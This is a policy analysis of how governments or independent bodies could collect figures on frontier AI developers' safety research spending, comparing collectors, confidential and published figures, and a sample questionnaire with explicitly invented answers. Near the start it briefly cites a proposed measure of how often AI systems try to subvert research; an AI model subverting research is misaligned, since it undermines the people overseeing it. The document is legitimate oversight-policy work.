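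Chan and colleagues name four measures as promising for confidential reporting: how much companies rely on AI systems in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the share of R&D spending that goes to compute. An R&D survey could collect the last two.

They rate measuring the distribution of compute as moderately to highly feasible, because developers probably track their compute closely to control costs. The main difficulty is sorting the compute by use. They also consider this information highly sensitive, since a competitor could learn from it how much compute a developer has and how productive its research is. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for pre-training, the first stage of training.

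Compute's share of R&D spending should be easier to collect, because companies already track that spending for budgets and taxes. Chan and colleagues consider the figure moderately sensitive, because it would show roughly how a company spends its research money but not which techniques it uses. They suggest that standard tax definitions of R&D could make the figures comparable. Many countries' laws refer to the Frascati Manual, so this measure may rely on the manual anyway.

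Both measures track automation rather than safety spending. The compute categories are stages of work, such as pre-training, evaluation and internal use of AI agents, and safety research would fall into several of them. Compute's share of spending is even less informative about safety. A developer that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff has a compute share of 80 percent. That share would not change if the developer stopped every safety experiment and gave the chips to capability researchers.

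Another of their measures, the number of researchers on each team, comes closer. But they recommend it for use by companies and outside researchers, not for confidential reporting to governments. Their example of a team, "trust and safety", also shows that team names can mislead, because such teams often enforce a company's rules for users and do little research.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might define categories differently, or understate automation for fear that a government would intervene. They suggest that independent organisations check the figures or collect them under contract. Who collects the figures could therefore affect how honestly companies answer.

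### The American statistical agencies

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics and the Census Bureau are the obvious candidates to run such a survey in the United States. They can require companies to answer, the law limits the answers to statistical use, and they already ask about AI. They could add questions about AI safety research to the Annual Business Survey, which has taken over the R&D questions.

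Their biggest weakness is capacity. The center received about $74 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*. The administration requested $44 million for 2026, and the White House (2026) requested the same amount for 2027, which the American Institute of Physics describes as a 41 percent cut. These are requests, and Congress rejected many of the cuts the administration wanted at other statistical agencies for 2026. In *2026 Midyear Update*, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) could not find the center's actual 2026 budget or its current number of staff.

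The center's parent agency, the National Science Foundation, has cut its staff by 30 percent, according to AERA's *NSF Updates*. Physics Today (2026) reports that the foundation's chief management officer called the remaining level of about 1,300 employees "too low".

A survey of five developers wouldn't cost much, but it would need a few skilled people who stayed for years. The center would struggle to provide them. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation’s Data at Risk* (2025) puts the center's budget per employee at roughly three times the median for federal statistical agencies. The center relies heavily on contractors, has few junior staff and doesn't fully control its own hiring. Contractors can process tens of thousands of forms, but they can't easily replace staff who remember how each developer classified its projects last year.

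The Census Bureau, which collects the answers, has more people but is shrinking too. Pierson and colleagues report that it lost 13 or 19 percent of its staff, depending on the measure, between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, although it has started hiring again. It has had no permanent director since early 2025.

Developers might also question the Bureau's independence. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, barred it from adding random noise to protect confidential answers, though it can still withhold figures or publish broader categories. The ban hardly matters for a safety survey, because the Bureau could publish a range instead. But Pierson and colleagues think the order undermines statistical agencies' legal authority over such decisions. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that the department might overrule the Bureau on other matters too.

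The existing survey is also slow. When War on the Rocks published *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* in August 2026, the center's latest data were for 2023. A separate form for the developers would avoid most of that delay.

### A Commerce Department industrial survey

The Commerce Department has already sent AI developers a different kind of compulsory survey. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued the survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful general-purpose models. That September, the bureau published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for companies to report quarterly on their training runs, security measures and safety tests, and on their plans for the next six months. They would not have had to report spending on safety research.

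The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government subpoena records, inspect a company's books and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau could probably use these powers to get a figure for AI safety research sooner than any statistical office could.

Developers might answer less frankly, though. The bureau promised confidentiality but did not promise to use the answers only for statistics. It wanted them partly to decide whether the government needed to act to make AI products safer and more reliable for defence. A developer that reported very little safety research would have reason to worry about what the bureau might do next.

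The Bureau of Economic Analysis, part of the same department, offers much stronger protection. It runs a compulsory survey of American businesses with foreign owners, and according to Hunton's *US Bureau of Economic Analysis Conducts Survey of US Businesses*, officials can't use the answers for taxation, investigation or regulation. Congress could give an AI safety survey the same protection.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the 2024 proposal. The department doesn't appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal. The department's power to run surveys comes from the act, so it could probably try again while that part of the act remains in force.

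### British, European and independent collectors

Britain's Office for National Statistics could cover Google DeepMind's work in London but probably couldn't make Anthropic report what it spends in California, so its total would omit most safety research at frontier developers.

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, as Chan and colleagues note, but the EU's work on AI investment would be little help. According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, a planned European AI Observatory will draw on the estimates by Fonteneau and colleagues, which have no safety category. They put AI investment in the EU at about €257 billion in 2023, almost thirteen times the annual target for 2030. The gap suggests that the estimate covers much more than the people who set the target had in mind. Skills account for 41 percent of the estimated investment and R&D for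 only 13 percent.

An AI safety institute would have the expertise that statistical offices lack. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models, so its staff could probably tell a new evaluation method from a routine test. But it appears to have no legal power to demand a company's spending figures, and developers might hesitate to show their budgets to the people who test their models. The institute's staff would be more useful as advisers to a statistical office, under the same confidentiality rules as the office's own employees.

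An independent organisation could start soonest. It could ask for worldwide figures, hire people who understand the research, and rewrite a bad question in weeks. But a developer could refuse to take part or leave after a bad year. A contract also wouldn't protect the answers from a court order the way census law does. If the developers paid for the survey, readers would wonder how hard the organisation had questioned them.

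| Collector | Power to compel answers | Knowledge of AI research | Likely speed | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American statistical agencies | Yes | Limited | Slow, unless they use a separate form | Statistics only |
| Commerce's industrial survey | Yes | Some | Quarterly | Wider government decisions |
| Office for National Statistics | Yes, for research in the UK | Limited | Annual | Statistics, with some exceptions |
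| AI safety institute | Probably not | Strong | Fast | Whatever it agrees with the developers |
| Independent organisation | No | Strong, if it hires well | Fast | Whatever its contracts allow |

The Census Bureau seems the best long-term choice, if it uses a separate form and brings in outside experts. No other collector on the list both makes answers compulsory and limits their use so strictly. An independent organisation could run a voluntary trial first, since the definitions need testing and the trial could start without a new law.

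### The case for confidential totals

Suppose a research manager has to classify a $200 million training project that makes models both safer and more useful. The manager has an obvious reason to call it safety research if journalists will compare the company's answer with its rivals'. The manager has less to gain from that label if only statisticians will see the answer, and can admit that the project is mostly commercial. The manager can also say which projects were hard to classify, which helps the statistical office improve the question.

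The main reason to use a statistical office instead of a regulator is that AI developers might answer more frankly in confidence. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and an industry that wanted to avoid regulation might still exaggerate.

Totals are also enough to answer some important questions. If safety's share of the industry's research fell from 8 to 5 percent in two years, a government might decide to fund more safety research at universities without needing to know which developer had cut back.

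Publishing each company's figures by name, by contrast, encourages people to rank companies by how much they spend. A developer could fall in the ranking by finding a cheaper way to run its safety experiments, or rise by wasting money. Companies might then choose expensive projects over useful ones.

### The case for named figures

An industry total can't show whether a particular company kept a promise. For example, it could not have shown whether OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team received the 20 percent of secured compute that the company had promised.

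Total spending can rise even when one developer makes a large cut. Suppose five developers spend $400, $250, $120, $60 and $20 million on safety research, a total of $850 million. The next year, the second developer halves its spending to $125 million, while the others increase theirs to $500, $160, $70 and $25 million. The total rises to $880 million, and readers may conclude that the industry is taking safety more seriously. Chan and colleagues warn in a related case that people may take more risks if they believe safety research is progressing well enough.

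An industry total is a fairly good guide to how much safety research the industry is doing if developers share their research and everyone uses it. But if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe by itself, the lowest developer's figure matters more, and a total doesn't show it. Both conditions probably hold to some extent. An interpretability method can help every developer that reads about it, but a developer's tests of its own model do little to protect people from a competitor's model.

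Investors, employees and customers also deal with individual companies. An investor in Anthropic would want to know how much Anthropic spends on safety research, and a researcher choosing between two job offers would want both employers' figures. Employees could compare a published figure with what they see at work. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended a voluntary way for company staff and third parties to report to the government. A similar channel could help catch a false safety figure.

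Figures that name individual companies can also come out much faster. IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) describes an OECD tracker that follows the quarterly reports of 60 of the world's largest corporate R&D investors. By November 2026 it covered the first half of the year and named Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics as having the fastest growth in R&D spending. The OECD can do this because the companies already publish their R&D spending. If frontier developers published a safety figure alongside their R&D spending, anyone could track it within months.

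Companies would have a strong incentive to choose the broadest definition of safety research. The risk of lawsuits over false statements should discourage publicly traded companies from lying outright, but it wouldn't do much to stop them from counting dual-purpose projects as safety research.

A survey could publish some figures by company name and keep other answers confidential. Named figures would do more to settle arguments about AI companies, which are mostly about whether a particular company is keeping its promises, but confidential answers would probably be more accurate.

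### A combined design

Under a combined design, developers would use one set of definitions for everything they report. Each would give the statistical office detailed answers in confidence and publish one figure, the percentage of its R&D spending that went to projects mainly for safety.

The office couldn't vouch for companies' headline figures, because saying that one was wrong would reveal the company's confidential answer. An outside auditor would have to check each headline figure against the company's project records. The audit would be separate from the survey, so companies would have no new reason to mislead the statisticians.

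If the office published the difference between the sum of developers' headline figures and its own confidential total, the survey would probably become less accurate. If developers claimed $1 billion in public and reported $700 million in private, readers would know that somebody was exaggerating. A company that exaggerated in public would therefore have a reason to repeat the exaggeration on the confidential form.

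Once every developer publishes a headline figure, the office has little reason to publish a total for the same thing. It could concentrate on what those figures leave out, such as dual-purpose research, as long as its totals didn't reveal any one company's answer.

Publishing the headline figure could be voluntary at first. Developers with high figures would presumably publish them, and people would ask why the others hadn't. That pressure might not be enough for a company with a very low figure to publish it, and very low figures are the ones people would most want to see. A legislature could then make publication compulsory. Chan and colleagues note that California already requires large frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI models, and a similar law could require the headline figure as well.

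### An illustrative questionnaire

The following questionnaire is an illustration, and no statistical office has adopted or tested it. The answers come from an invented developer and cover its worldwide operations for a single calendar year.

| Question | Invented answer | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How much did the company spend on R&D, counting depreciation instead of equipment purchases? | $5 billion | The office |
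| 2. What percentage went to projects whose main purpose was to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm? Give a low and a high estimate. | 6 to 8 percent | The office sees the range; the company publishes the midpoint, 7 percent |
| 3. What percentage went to other projects that had this as a written aim? | 15 to 25 percent | The office; the public sees an industry figure if it is safe to publish |
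| 4. How many full-time-equivalent staff worked on the projects in question 2, and on all R&D? | 120 of 1,000 | As for question 3 |
| 5. What percentage of research compute went to the projects in question 2? | 6 percent | As for question 3 |
| 6. How much did the company pay others for safety research, and how much did it donate? | $20 million and $5 million | The office |
| 7. How much did it spend on safety operations, such as running established tests and misuse classifiers? | $150 million | As for question 3 |
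| 8. Which projects changed category this year, and what would last year's answer to question 2 have been under the new categories? | One project; 7 percent instead of 9 | The office sees the project; the company publishes the revised figure |

Without question 8, this developer's published share would seem to have fallen from 9 to 7 percent, when the developer had only reclassified a project.

The office would also need a rule for who has to answer. The 2024 Commerce proposal covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The department expected to update the threshold as technology advanced. A safety survey would have to do the same, or it would gradually include companies far from the frontier. The office could also copy the foreign-ownership survey,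 in which every business above a set threshold has to report even if nobody contacts it, so that new developers would have to report without being identified first.

Before asking for any figures, the office should send every developer the same twenty invented project descriptions and ask which ones it would count under questions 2 and 3. This would take each company a day or two and reveal no secrets. If the developers disagreed about six of the twenty, the office could rewrite the instructions and repeat the test before anyone compared the developers' spending.
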